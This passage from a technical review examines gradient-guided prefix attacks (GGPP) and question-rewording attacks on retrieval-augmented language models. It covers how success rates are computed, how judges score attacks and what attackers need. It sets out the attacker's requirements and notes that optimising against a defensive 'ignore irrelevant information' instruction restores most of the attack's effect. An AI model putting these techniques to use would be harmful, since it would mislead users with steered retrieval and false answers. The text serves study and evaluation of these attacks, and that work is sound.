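3. Choose a set of positions and replace the tokens there with random picks from the lists.
4. Compute the loss for the altered prefix, and keep the change only if the loss is the lowest so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible set of positions.
6. Stop if the target passage is in the top k and the original passage is not. Otherwise, start another round.

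GCG changes one token in each test, whereas GGPP can change several. A five-token prefix has 31 possible sets of positions to change, and the published procedure tests one altered prefix for each set in every round. In 26 of these tests, at least two tokens change. A ten-token prefix has 1,023 possible sets.

When no single swap lowers the loss, a search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements gets stuck. Changing several tokens together can help. However, the gradient estimates each swap's effect assuming the other tokens stay the same, so two swaps that look good separately may work badly together. Step 4 rejects such combinations because it measures the actual loss.

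The search stops once the target is in the top k and the original has dropped out of it. With k = 10, the search can end with the target in tenth place and the original in eleventh. With k = 1, the target has to rank first, but the original can be second. Wang and Yu use the same rule to stop their search.

GGPP's pseudocode replaces tokens with other tokens from the vocabulary and never optimises a continuous prefix, but later papers sometimes describe the method differently. Wang and Yu say that it optimises "a small continuous prefix" by gradient descent and then converts the result back to tokens. The confusion may come from the GGPP paper's own summary of the algorithm, which uses the phrase "adjust the prompt's embedding coordinate". Xu and colleagues correctly refer to "optimized tokens" but say that GGPP appends them, when it puts them before the question.

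Every prefix that GGPP tests consists of tokens, so the measured score applies to a prefix that an attacker could use, as long as the typed text converts back to the same tokens. Special markers may not convert back correctly, because some systems remove them or treat them as ordinary characters.

### Embeddings from a single token

Many embedding models use only the last token's vector instead of averaging all of them, because in a causal model only that vector depends on the whole text. According to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Qwen3 Embedding uses the last token, SGPT takes an average weighted by position, and NV-Embed removes the causal restriction during training. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) compares averaging with last-token embeddings and finds that the latter get much worse as texts grow longer, because all the information has to pass through one vector.

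GGPP's loss can use any of these embeddings, as long as the attacker can compute a gradient. With a last-token embedding, the prefix can only change the last token's vector through the model's attention layers, rather than also contributing directly to an average. Early tokens may have less influence on that vector in long texts, but most questions are short, so this may not offer much protection.

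The later version of the GGPP paper also tests SFR-Embedding-Mistral, an embedding model from Salesforce. Hu and colleagues define the embedding as an average, but this model's configuration uses the last token's vector, according to Hugging Face's *Add first-party Sentence Transformers support + README snippet*, a proposed change to the model's files. The proposal also adds an end-of-text marker automatically, so the vector always comes from that marker rather than from the question's last word. Either the experiment used an average and didn't test the model as users normally run it, or it used the last token and the paper's formula doesn't describe what the researchers did.

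Other results suggest averaging isn't essential. Wang and Yu ran GGPP for comparison on BERT embeddings, which come from a single marker at the start of the text, and placed the optimised tokens after the question. GGPP still moved target passages to first place more often than random tokens did.

### What the attacker must have

To run the search, an attacker needs four things:

- the weights of the embedding model
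- the question
- the original passage
- the target passage

With the retriever's weights, the attacker can compute not only gradients but also embeddings for the question and both passages, without access to the system's stored embeddings. The passage embeddings match the stored ones only if the attacker has each passage exactly as the system stores it, because splitting a document differently changes the passages and therefore their embeddings.

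The search also uses the exact wording of the question, so the prefix may stop working if the user rephrases the question, because the embedding changes. The search must also account for any other text that the system embeds with the question. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate fell when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, but including that instruction in the search restored most of the effect.

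An attacker can sometimes find the original passage by asking the unaltered question, if the system displays its sources. Computing the loss doesn't require the rest of the store, as Hu and colleagues point out, but the stopping rule depends on how the target and the original rank against all other passages. The researchers built the stores for their experiments themselves, with 1,000 entries in each, so they could check the rankings directly.

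An attacker without a copy of the store could test a promising prefix by submitting it and looking at the retrieved passages, if the system shows them. Otherwise, the attacker could build a substitute store from public texts on the same subject, such as biographies of other laureates. A prefix that works on the substitute could still fail on the real system if its store contains a passage that outranks the target.

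## How often does it work, and what do the percentages count?

In the 2024 experiments, GGPP's success varied widely with the model and the document store. Hu and colleagues built four stores of 1,000 entries each, one from the film database IMDB and the others on basketball players, books and Nobel Prize winners. They computed embeddings with GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, language models from 2021 to 2023. They later added SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the only one of the four models built for retrieval. Each prefix had five or ten tokens.

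Their main measure is top-k success, the share of questions for which the target passage is among the first k results. They report it for k = 1 and k = 10. Two results give an idea of the spread:

| Embedding model and store | Target ranks first | Target in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B, IMDB | 68.4% | 88.6% |
| Mistral-7B, basketball players | 11.3% | 29.6% |

A random ranking would place a given passage in the top ten of 1,000 only 1% of the time, and even the lower figures are well above that.

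The stores were small, though, which made the attack easier. A target in tenth place has nine passages ahead of it. If the store grew a hundredfold, to 100,000 entries of the same kind, about 900 passages would be ahead, putting the target well outside the top ten. The Wikipedia store of Lewis and colleagues was far larger still, and GGPP's loss does nothing to keep the extra passages from outranking the target.

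### Which questions count

Hu and colleagues left out questions on which retrieval had already failed without a prefix. For GPT-J-6B on IMDB, that left 51.5% of the questions, and the 68.4% is a share of those. As a share of all questions, it is 0.684 × 0.515, or about 35%. For every 1,000 questions, the results work out as follows:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Retrieval failed without a prefix | 485 |
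| Prefix put the target first | 352 |
| Prefix put the target between second and tenth | 104 |
| Prefix left the target outside the top ten | 59 |

Dropping the failures makes sense because an attacker can't make a system lose a correct passage it never found. The 68.4% is relevant to attacks on questions the system handles well, while the 35% is closer to the share of all questions on which an attack would make a difference.

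The retriever used embeddings from GPT-J-6B, a model trained to predict text, and the system failed on 485 questions, almost half, without any interference. A retriever that separates its passages so poorly may be easier to push from one passage to another, so the high success rate may partly reflect a weak retriever.

It is also unclear how strictly the filter worked. In the Fred Astaire example from IMDB, the "original" passage is about the wrong actor, so pushing it out removed nothing useful from the results.

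Later work on altered questions uses a similar denominator but makes the conversion easier. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reword a question while keeping the retrieved passage fixed. They count a success only if the answer was faithful to the passage before the change and unfaithful after it. They also report clean accuracy, the share of all original questions that get a faithful answer, and adversarial accuracy, the share that still do after the attack.

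For example, Llama-3.1-8B had a clean accuracy of 53.2% on FaithEval, a test set whose passages contain deliberate falsehoods. An adapted version of GCG had a success rate of 24.0% on the questions the model had answered correctly. The attack therefore changed the outcome for 12.8% of all questions, or about one in eight, and reduced accuracy to 40.4%.

The denominator can also exclude questions on which the attack already worked before optimisation. In the Joint-GCG experiments, Wang and colleagues planted documents that stated a false answer and added optimised tokens to them. When they used GCG on the generator alone, Llama 3 gave the chosen answer to 72.0% of the test questions from Natural Questions. Among the questions where the document had failed before optimisation, the rate was 41.5%. GGPP has no comparable figure, because Hu and colleagues don't report what happens when the prefix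 is just the target's name.

Filtering can leave very few questions from which to calculate a success rate. *RAGuard* (2026), which tests a defence against planted documents, reports success rates of 10.1% when poisoned documents made up 10% of the store and 2.9% when they made up 20%. More poisoned documents would normally help the attacker. *RAGuard* attributes the drop to the number of attackable questions, which ranged from 33 to 190 per condition. With 33 questions, one more success raises the rate by about 3 percentage points.

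Other researchers don't filter the questions. *GuardRAG* (2026), another defence paper, calculates its percentages over all the questions it evaluates, so they would differ from GGPP's even if the two attacks worked equally often.

### GGPP against random tokens

Wang and Yu compare GGPP with random tokens, a better baseline than chance because adding any text to a question moves its embedding a little. They tested BERT embeddings on four datasets, with five tokens after the question and a sample of 1,000 documents and 100 queries for each dataset.

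| Dataset | GGPP: first | Random: first | GGPP: top ten | Random: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 14.6% | 0.0% | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| FiQA | 10.5% | 1.1% | 48.0% | 12.2% |
| FEVER | 12.2% | 1.0% | 54.5% | 15.2% |
| MS MARCO | 83.0% | 34.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

On the first three datasets, GGPP's gradient search brought the target into the top ten for about half of queries, compared with 11% to 15% for random tokens. It put the target in first place for only between one in ten and one in seven queries.

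GGPP's apparent best result, 100% on MS MARCO (a set of questions typed into the Bing search engine), comes mostly from the test conditions, since random tokens also got the target into the top ten for 76% of those queries. Wang and Yu suggest the reason is that the collection is relatively small and repetitive. All four stores had 1,000 documents, so size can't be the reason, but repetition could be if many passages score almost the same and a small change to the query reorders them.

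The random baseline was also stronger than a single random string. The paper lists an average of 20 to 44 iterations for this baseline, so it apparently made several dozen attempts per query.

Wang and Yu describe 100 queries per dataset, but the SciFact rates shown here fit a total of 96 (14 out of 96 is 14.6%), and the rates for the top 20 fit 92. They may have dropped queries whose target already ranked high enough. On FEVER, GGPP's success rate fell from 54.5% for the top ten to 40.8% for the top 20. The rate could not fall if both figures described the same altered queries, because any passage in the top ten is also in the top 20. They probably ran a separate search for each k. Their stopping rule also requires the original passage to leave the top k, which becomes harder as k grows.

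GGPP achieved first place on 14 of 96 SciFact queries, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 23%. The best version of Wang and Yu's own search succeeded on 19 of the 96, but with so few queries, this difference is too small to show that their search is better.

These figures, from researchers who didn't develop GGPP, support the claim that a gradient search can steer a retriever. They don't replicate the 2024 numbers, because the model, the stores and the position of the tokens were all different.

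### What the baselines and settings explain

Hu and colleagues found that GGPP did better than both GCG and the trigger method of Wallace and colleagues. But GGPP differs from these methods in more than one way. Unlike the baselines, it starts from important words in the target passage, and it can also change several tokens at once.

GGPP's advantage could therefore come mostly from its starting words, whose separate effect Hu and colleagues show for only one question. To separate that effect from that of the rest of the method, researchers would have to run GCG from the same starting words and GGPP from arbitrary ones. The published comparisons show that GGPP as a whole works better than older methods, but not which part is responsible.

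They also varied λ, the weight on pushing the question away from the original passage. Success peaked at λ = 0.5, although the default is 1. A smaller λ reduces the overshoot past the target, which may be why. With the target t and the original o scaled to length 1, the cosine loss is lowest in the direction t − λo. If the two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.9, this direction has the following similarities to them:

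| λ | Similarity to target | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

At 0.5, the ideal question is still close to the target but clearly separated from the original, while at 1 it is far from both. Real prefixes may never get that far, so this is only a possible explanation for the peak. Results with the default weight may slightly understate what GGPP can do.

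Hu and colleagues suggest reasons why the attack worked less often on some models than on others, but they didn't test those reasons separately. The models differ in vocabulary size, training data and architecture, so comparing the attack's success rates across them can't show which difference matters.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Mistral-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a version of the same model trained further for retrieval. Even that comparison is uncertain, because it is unclear from the paper whether SFR-Embedding-Mistral ran with its usual last-token embedding.

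Research on planted documents confirms that retrievers vary greatly under white-box attack. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested Contriever, a widely used older retriever, and found attack success rates of 49.0% to 94.4% with ten adversarial documents and 89.3% to 99.5% with 50. Newer retrievers built on language models, especially GTE, ReasonIR and Qwen3, were clearly more robust, though training for reasoning didn't reliably help. A rate measured on GPT-J-6B is therefore a poor guide to how a current retriever would perform, but these attacks on documents don't show how large the difference would be for prefixes.

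### From a retrieved passage to a false answer

GGPP's retrieval figures count only retrieved passages, whereas papers on planted documents usually count false answers as well. Some of these papers use "hit rate" for the share of questions for which the attacker's document reaches the top k, and others use "retrieval attack success rate". Both are the same as top-k success, except that the attacker wrote the document. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, but only 57.5% of answers counted as successful attacks. That is a drop of 27 percentage points, even though the attacker wrote the document to mislead the generator. GGPP's target passages are ordinary entries that don't mention the question, so the drop from retrieval to false answers could well be larger.

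Wang and Yu measured what happens to answers when a query retrieves an unrelated passage. They tested 500 questions from each of two datasets, using suffixes from their own search rather than GGPP, and gave the generator ten passages. Their strictest measure is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

| Dataset | Target reached the top ten | Exact match before | Exact match after |
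|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 53.4% | 32.2% | 23.6% |
| NQ-Open | 99.8% | 78.2% | 66.6% |

On NQ-Open, the attack got the target passage into the top ten for 499 of 500 questions, but exact match fell by less than 12 percentage points. In most cases the target ranked below first place and shared the prompt with nine other passages, which could still contain the correct answer.

The target's rank seems to affect exact match, which on SQuAD was 5.3% when the target came first and 16.2% when it was lower in the top ten. Some of this gap may arise because the two groups contain different questions. Questions on which the attack failed had an exact match of 34.8%, slightly above the 32.2% for all questions before the attack, which suggests that these questions were already easier.

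A fall in exact match is also an untargeted result. It shows that more answers were wrong or worded differently, but not that any answer was the one an attacker wanted.

The choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose a prefix puts the passage on Fischer in fourth place and leaves the passage on Ernst in third. The generated answer is that Ernst won for his work on magnetic resonance and that the work on sandwich compounds was Fischer's.

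| Measure | What counts | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 success | The target passage ranks first | Failure |
| Top-10 success | The target passage is in the top ten | Success |
| Answer success by string match | The chosen wrong answer appears anywhere in the reply | Success |
| Answer success by a judge model | A language model decides that the reply gives the chosen wrong answer | Failure |
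| Error rate | The reply is wrong in any way | No error |

The attack "succeeds" on two of the five measures, although the user gets a correct answer.

### String matching and judge models

String matching is still common. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *GuardRAG*, from October 2026, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains the chosen wrong answer. Wang and colleagues used the same rule for Joint-GCG, citing earlier work that found negligible differences between it and human evaluation.

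Checking whether the reply contains the chosen answer's letters can count a failed attack as a success. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a chosen answer "no" and the reply "I do not know", which counts as a success because "not" and "know" both contain "no".

The rule can also miss successful attacks when it searches for the correct answer instead of the false one. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes a reply that hedges between two answers. String matching counts the attack as failed because the reply includes the correct date, 1850. In another case, the reply supports the false answer, but the attack again counts as failed because the false answer is a longer phrase that contains the correct one, "midpiece".

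Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same replies by whether they contained the attacker's chosen answer and by whether they endorsed it. They planted one false passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. The chosen answer appeared in 60 replies, but a judge model classified only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as uncertain.

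Some of the 60 replies also weren't caused by the attack. With a clean store, 17 replies already contained the chosen wrong answer, and only 46 of the 60 were new. Comparing each reply with the system's reply without an attack removes such cases. Hu and colleagues' filter does something similar for retrieval.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a conclusion. When Dahal and Xiong added a defence called TrustRAG, string matching still found 60 successes, which made the defence look useless, but the judge counted 11. They read the 20 replies in which the chosen wrong answer appeared with the defence on but not without it. In 14, the model mentioned that answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

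A judge model makes errors of its own. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compared a judge with the majority vote of three researchers on 300 replies, 100 from each of three datasets, and the judge agreed with the majority on 285 (95%). The agreement rate depends on whether it includes replies on which the judge gave no definite verdict. In Dahal and Xiong's check of 95 replies with a defined target, the judge gave a definite verdict on 69 and matched the human label on 64, which is 93% of the definite verdicts but 67% of all 95 replies.

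High agreement can also hide a bias that matters most when an attack is weak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected result as:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

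On HotpotQA, the judge in *ToxicRAG* recognised 73 of 75 real successes (a TPR of 0.973) and wrongly accepted 5 of 25 failures (an FPR of 0.20). The measured success rate was 78%, close to the true 75%. The same judge could overstate a weak attack much more. If an attack really worked 10% of the time, the formula gives a measured rate of 0.097 + 0.18, or about 28%, almost three times the true rate. The 28% is rough because the false positive rate is based on only 25 replies.

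Chouldechova and colleagues warn that nonsensical strings, such as optimised tokens, may confuse the model into giving incoherent replies, and that judges may mistake some of these replies for successes. They recommend checking the judge separately for each attack method and each target model.

### One attempt or many

A success rate also depends on how many attempts each question gets. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an "attack success rate" normally measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is:

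1 − (1 − p)^K

If each response independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance that at least one of K = 392 responses succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had compared two ways of making Llama-2-13B-Chat comply with harmful requests and reported 89% for one and 31% for the other, which was GCG. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. In their own test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request, at a setting that made the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

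Retrieval always produces the same ranking for the same prefix, question and store, so asking again wouldn't raise GGPP's top-k rates. But GGPP tests many prefixes for each question during its search, and a success means that at least one worked. The rate would probably rise with more rounds of search, as Zhang and colleagues' rates for forcing exact strings rose with more runs.

Counting this way is fair for an attacker who has the retriever's weights and a copy of the store, because they can test every prefix privately and use only one that works. The GGPP experiments don't measure the success rate for an attacker without the store, which could be considerably lower.

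### Is it still the same question?

An attack on a question is meaningful only if the altered question still asks for the same thing. If a user replaced "Ernst" with "Fischer", retrieving the passage on Fischer would not be an error.

Sharma and colleagues count a changed answer as a success only if the altered question is equivalent to the original, meaning that each entails the other. A language model judges equivalence. When two people checked 150 examples, their agreement with the model on equivalence was 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with it on whether the answer was unfaithful was higher, at 0.80 and 0.86. Judging whether two questions mean the same thing seems to be harder than judging whether an answer follows a passage.

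GGPP's search has no such condition. It leaves the original question intact, but the added words can change what the whole text is about. The prefix in the Ernst example contains Fischer's full name. A person reading the result would probably still answer about Ernst, because the question names him and gives his birth date, but they might also wonder whether the user wanted a comparison of the two men. A retriever limited to one passage can cover only one of them. Returning the passage on Fischer is a poor result for this user, but it isn't clearly a malfunction.

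Prefixes made of meaningless fragments don't raise this problem. One method that Sharma and colleagues test appends up to three tokens to the question and changes nothing else. They accept the result as equivalent because the tokens introduce no new content or assumptions. A GGPP prefix of fragments could be accepted for the same reason, but not one that names another laureate.

If most successful prefixes named the target, the 68.4% would largely show that retrievers respond to names, as their designers intend, whereas if most were fragments, it would show that text with no apparent meaning can redirect a search. The paper's appendix contains both kinds, but the published success rates don't separate them.

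## Can a prefix override the right passage?

To make a model answer "sandwich compounds" when the passage on Ernst is already in the prompt, a prefix has to change how the generator uses that passage. Researchers have studied this effect much less than the effect of prefixes on retrieval, and most of their experiments test an easier goal than producing a chosen false answer.

### How a model weighs a passage against its training

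A passage and the facts stored in a generator's weights both affect the probability of each possible next token, and the answer depends on which has more influence. The generator has no separate step for checking whether the passage is reliable.

*Memory vs. Context?* tested whether 31 models would answer from memory or repeat a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. Averaged over all the models, replies matched the memorised answer 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for company founders. The smaller models often hadn't memorised the founders, so they had no stored answer to give instead of the false one.

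Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Post-training, which turns a plain text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. Across six kinds of fact, it made memorised answers 21 percentage points more common in Ministral-3 Instruct but 13 points less common in Qwen3. All 31 models became more likely to follow the false claim when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it.

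*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignored context that conflicted with their training. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models perform worse when they have to answer against their training in every kind of task that requires knowledge, but not in tasks that mainly involve copying from the passage. Answering a question is close to copying when the retrieved passage states the answer, so the model should be more likely to follow the passage in that case.

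Irrelevant text can also affect whether a model follows the context or its memory. In one test, *Memory vs. Context?* inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this filler, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. Other model families often followed it less, with drops of up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 points in Ministral-3. The form of the question had an even larger effect. Switching from a question-and-answer format to an unfinished sentence beginning with "Of course" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by up to 95 points.

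If a RAG prompt puts the passages before the question, an adversarial prefix sits in the same place as the plant-cell paragraph. The prefix is much shorter, but the plant-cell result shows why a test of an optimised prefix needs an unoptimised control of the same length. Without that control, the extra text alone might explain the change in answers.

In these tests, a false statement contradicted a true memory. When the passage is true, the memory may be true, missing or false, which affects how far a prefix has to shift the odds. A toy calculation illustrates this with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the true answer's probability divided by the false answer's. Suppose the passage on Ernst adds 4 to the log-odds of magnetic resonance over sandwich compounds.

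| What the model learned in training | From the weights | From the passage | Total | How many times likelier the true answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | +3 | +4 | +7 | about 1,100 |
| Nothing about Ernst | 0 | +4 | +4 | about 55 |
| The chosen false answer | −3 | +4 | +1 | about 2.7 |

The prefix has to outweigh the total evidence to make the false answer more likely than the true one. Real models don't simply add up evidence, but the order of difficulty is probably right. The attack is easiest when the model would already give the false answer without the passage, but then the attacker can't choose that answer freely. If the model would otherwise answer that Ernst won for discovering a vitamin, weakening the passage's influence won't produce an answer about sandwich compounds.

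### The loss when the passage is fixed

A gradient search can aim at the chosen answer directly by using its negative log-likelihood as the loss. If the passage c stays the same, the average loss per token for a prefix a is:

L(a) = −(1/m) Σ log P(tⱼ | c, a ⊕ q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Here q is the question, ⊕ joins two texts, and t₁ to tₘ are the tokens of the chosen answer. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this form to optimise tokens at the end of a passage.

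In a working RAG system, the prefix can also change which passage the retriever returns. Experimenters can rule this out by putting the right passage into the prompt themselves, so that any change in the answer comes from the generator.

In the Ernst example, most of the loss would come from "sandwich", which the passage makes unlikely. The next word, "compounds", is easy to predict once "sandwich" is there.

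Even when the loss on the answer alone is low, the model can correct itself in the next sentence, as Llama-2 did in some replies in *LLM Lies*. Dinh Ho and colleagues end their target with a full stop and the marker that closes the model's turn, so lowering the loss also makes the model more likely to stop there.

### Celebrities' occupations

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues tested whether GGPP can change a model's answers. They asked GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B about the occupations of 300 celebrities from Wikidata, using five-token prefixes. For each model, they plotted how often it gave the chosen wrong occupation (the success rate) and how often it gave any wrong occupation (the error rate).

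The models answered without retrieval, so the experiment shows at most that a prefix can compete with a model's memory. In the toy table, the lack of retrieval would put a zero in the passage column.

It is hard to judge even whether a prefix overrides the model's memory. An error shows the prefix's effect only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly, and models of that generation had large gaps in their knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* found that the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, recalled 53% of the facts when it was given no conflicting statement. Many celebrities have also had more than one occupation, so it isn't always clear which answers are wrong.

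Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a sentence in the prompt telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". This instruction lowers GGPP's success rate, but including it in the search for a prefix restores much of the attack's effect. The search tests each candidate prefix alongside the fixed instruction and keeps the ones that lower the loss.

With the instruction, the success rate stayed about the same on GPT-J-6B and Qwen-7B but was significantly lower on Mistral-7B. These rates are apparently for prefixes optimised with the instruction, since the paper presents them directly after describing the adapted search, but the chart's description doesn't confirm this. The adapted search requires the attacker to know the instruction's wording, which a system's operator could keep secret or change.

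### Changing the question but not its meaning

In the rewording experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the prompt contained the same passage before and after the question was reworded, as if a perfect retriever had returned it both times. The question also kept its meaning, so a faithful model should still have been able to answer it from the passage.

They tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They also tested five models that they treated as closed and reached through an interface: Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and MiniMax-M2.1. They adapted several existing attacks:

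- GCG swaps words inside the question. BERT proposes replacements that fit the sentence, a filter removes those that move the question's embedding too far, and the gradient ranks the rest.
- AutoDAN replaces words with synonyms.
- PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the question repeatedly, guided by a judge model's scores.
- SECA also uses a language model to rewrite the question. It selects rewrites by the loss on open models and by the judge's score on closed ones.
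- SRA leaves the question's wording alone and adds up to three tokens after it.

The questions came from three datasets. FailSafeQA uses long financial filings, ANAH-v2 covers people, places and events, and FaithEval uses deliberately false passages. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the five models in each group, counting only questions the model had answered faithfully before the attack.

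| Attack | Models | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Open | 0–21% | 0–7% | 2–27% |
| AutoDAN | Open | 0–3% | 0–2% | 0–11% |
| PAIR | Open | 4–27% | 4–25% | 10–48% |
| SECA | Open | 15–55% | 19–31% | 35–61% |
| SRA | Open | 17–64% | 6–53% | 41–82% |
| PAIR | Closed | 12–24% | 16–24% | 35–50% |
| SECA | Closed | 16–51% | 10–40% | 47–70% |

The gradient search, GCG, never succeeded on more than 27% of questions, and it failed completely against Qwen3-4B on two of the three datasets. Adding up to three tokens worked on 6% to 82% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. The 70% in the last row is for GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, where black-box rewriting cut the share of faithful answers from 72% to 22%.

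These rates come from small samples. The captions give 100 examples, but every accuracy figure for the closed models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests there were 50. The 82% would then be 22 of 27 questions, and GCG's 27% would be 6 of 22. The 95% confidence interval for the GCG figure would run from about 13% to 48%.

All three attacks with high maximum rates did best on FaithEval, where the passages are false, so an unfaithful answer can be true. One passage argues that devil facial tumour disease, a cancer that Tasmanian devils spread by biting each other, is non-infectious. After a rewrite by PAIR, MiniMax-M2.1 called the disease a transmissible cancer, which is correct but counts as a successful attack because it contradicts the passage.

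The other two datasets are therefore better evidence about overriding a right passage. On these, SECA succeeded against GPT-5-mini on 24% to 25% of questions instead of 70%. That is still substantial for rewording alone, especially since the model had answered at least 94% of the original questions faithfully.

### What held the gradient search back

GCG's rates were low partly because the search was small. Sharma and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 64 candidates each, compared with 500 rounds of 512 candidates in the main experiments by Zou and colleagues. The requirement to preserve meaning limited GCG even more.

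In a separate test on FaithEval, Sharma and colleagues varied how similar the altered question's embedding had to be to the original's during the search. GCG succeeded on 80% to 100% of questions against Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-1B before the final check on meaning, but never on more than 20% after it. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 12 to 15 questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

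Neither set of rates shows how well a prefix would do, because word swaps alter the question itself and a prefix doesn't. The higher rates come from swaps made without checking meaning, which GGPP's search doesn't check either. But once a question means something else, the passage may no longer answer it, and replying that the passage contains no answer could be correct.

SRA is the closest of these attacks to an adversarial prefix, because it keeps the question and adds tokens to it. In one example, the passage says experts initially suspected the Yangsan Fault of causing the 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. Llama3.2-1B answered correctly until the attack added the letter "A" after the question. The model then continued the text as a multiple-choice quiz that listed the Yangsan Fault as an option, but chose water injection by a geothermal plant.

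Here, adding a single letter made a model give a false answer even though its prompt included the right passage. But SRA selects tokens that lead to any unfaithful reply, so the attacker didn't choose this particular error. The effect may also depend little on the search. A question followed by "A" looks like the start of a quiz, and a small model may continue it as one regardless of who adds the letter. The published tables don't include a control with random or hand-picked tokens.

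### How reliable the judge was

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged the meaning of each altered question and the faithfulness of each answer. It checked answers against five criteria, including whether the passage supported every important claim and whether the answer invented details. An answer that failed any one criterion counted as unfaithful.

Two annotators checked 150 examples and agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the judge. Their kappa was 0.79 on whether answers were faithful but only 0.63 on whether two questions meant the same thing, so even the human labels are an uncertain standard for the second judgment.

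The judge missed few unfaithful answers but labelled too many answers as unfaithful. One annotator agreed with 75% of its "unfaithful" labels and the other with 87%. If the same error rates applied to GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, the 70% success rate would be about 53% by one annotator's standard and about 65% by the other's. This correction is rough because the error rates come from a mixture of models, attacks and datasets.

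Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was also one of the models under test, so it might have favoured its own answers. To check, Sharma and colleagues measured its agreement with the two annotators on its own replies and on GPT-5-nano's. Kappa was 0.83 and 0.89 on its own replies and 0.81 with both annotators on GPT-5-nano's, so there was no sign of bias.

Some of the accepted rewordings are doubtful. One successful GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B changed a question about the total "number of shares" of common stock on a certain date to one about the total "number per share", which is either a different question or nonsense. The model replied that it could not answer, which is arguably reasonable.

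### An abstention is not a chosen falsehood

GCG, AutoDAN and the open-model version of SECA were optimised toward the same target, "Unable to answer". The other attacks aimed at any unfaithful reply. None of the attacks was designed to make a model state a particular false fact.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. Each failure could have several labels or none.

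| Attack | Models | Abstained or hedged | Misread the passage | Reasoned badly | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Open | 39.6% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| AutoDAN | Open | 45.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 9.1% |
| PAIR | Open | 44.3% | 21.7% | 30.2% | 8.5% |
| SECA | Open | 56.4% | 21.3% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| SRA | Open | 33.2% | 21.9% | 23.9% | 8.9% |
| PAIR | Closed | 23.4% | 15.9% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
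| SECA | Closed | 22.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% | 10.7% |

Abstention was the most common failure for every attack on the open models, even PAIR and SRA, which weren't designed to cause it. The target string therefore can't fully explain it. On the closed models, bad reasoning was more common.

An abstention can do harm. If a company filing lists its competitors and the system replies that it can't name them, the reply is wrong about the passage and the user loses the benefit of retrieval. But the reply doesn't make the user believe a falsehood chosen by the attacker, as a targeted attack on an answer must.

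Abstention is probably an easier target, too. In the published examples, models from four families give exactly the same reply, "Unable to answer based on given passages". This suggests that the prompt included this sentence as the reply to use when the passages don't cover a question. If so, the gradient search only had to make the model use a permitted reply at the wrong time, whereas no prompt would include a specific answer like "sandwich compounds" as a standard reply.

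The failures other than abstention are better evidence that rewording can produce false answers, and they made up the majority of failures on closed models. They show that a correct passage doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when the question's meaning stays the same. But these failures are untargeted. The tests covered mostly small, fast models, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger reasoning models would fail in the same ways.

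### The nearest tests of a chosen false answer

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have optimised a prefix toward a particular false answer while keeping the correct passage in the prompt, though several came close.

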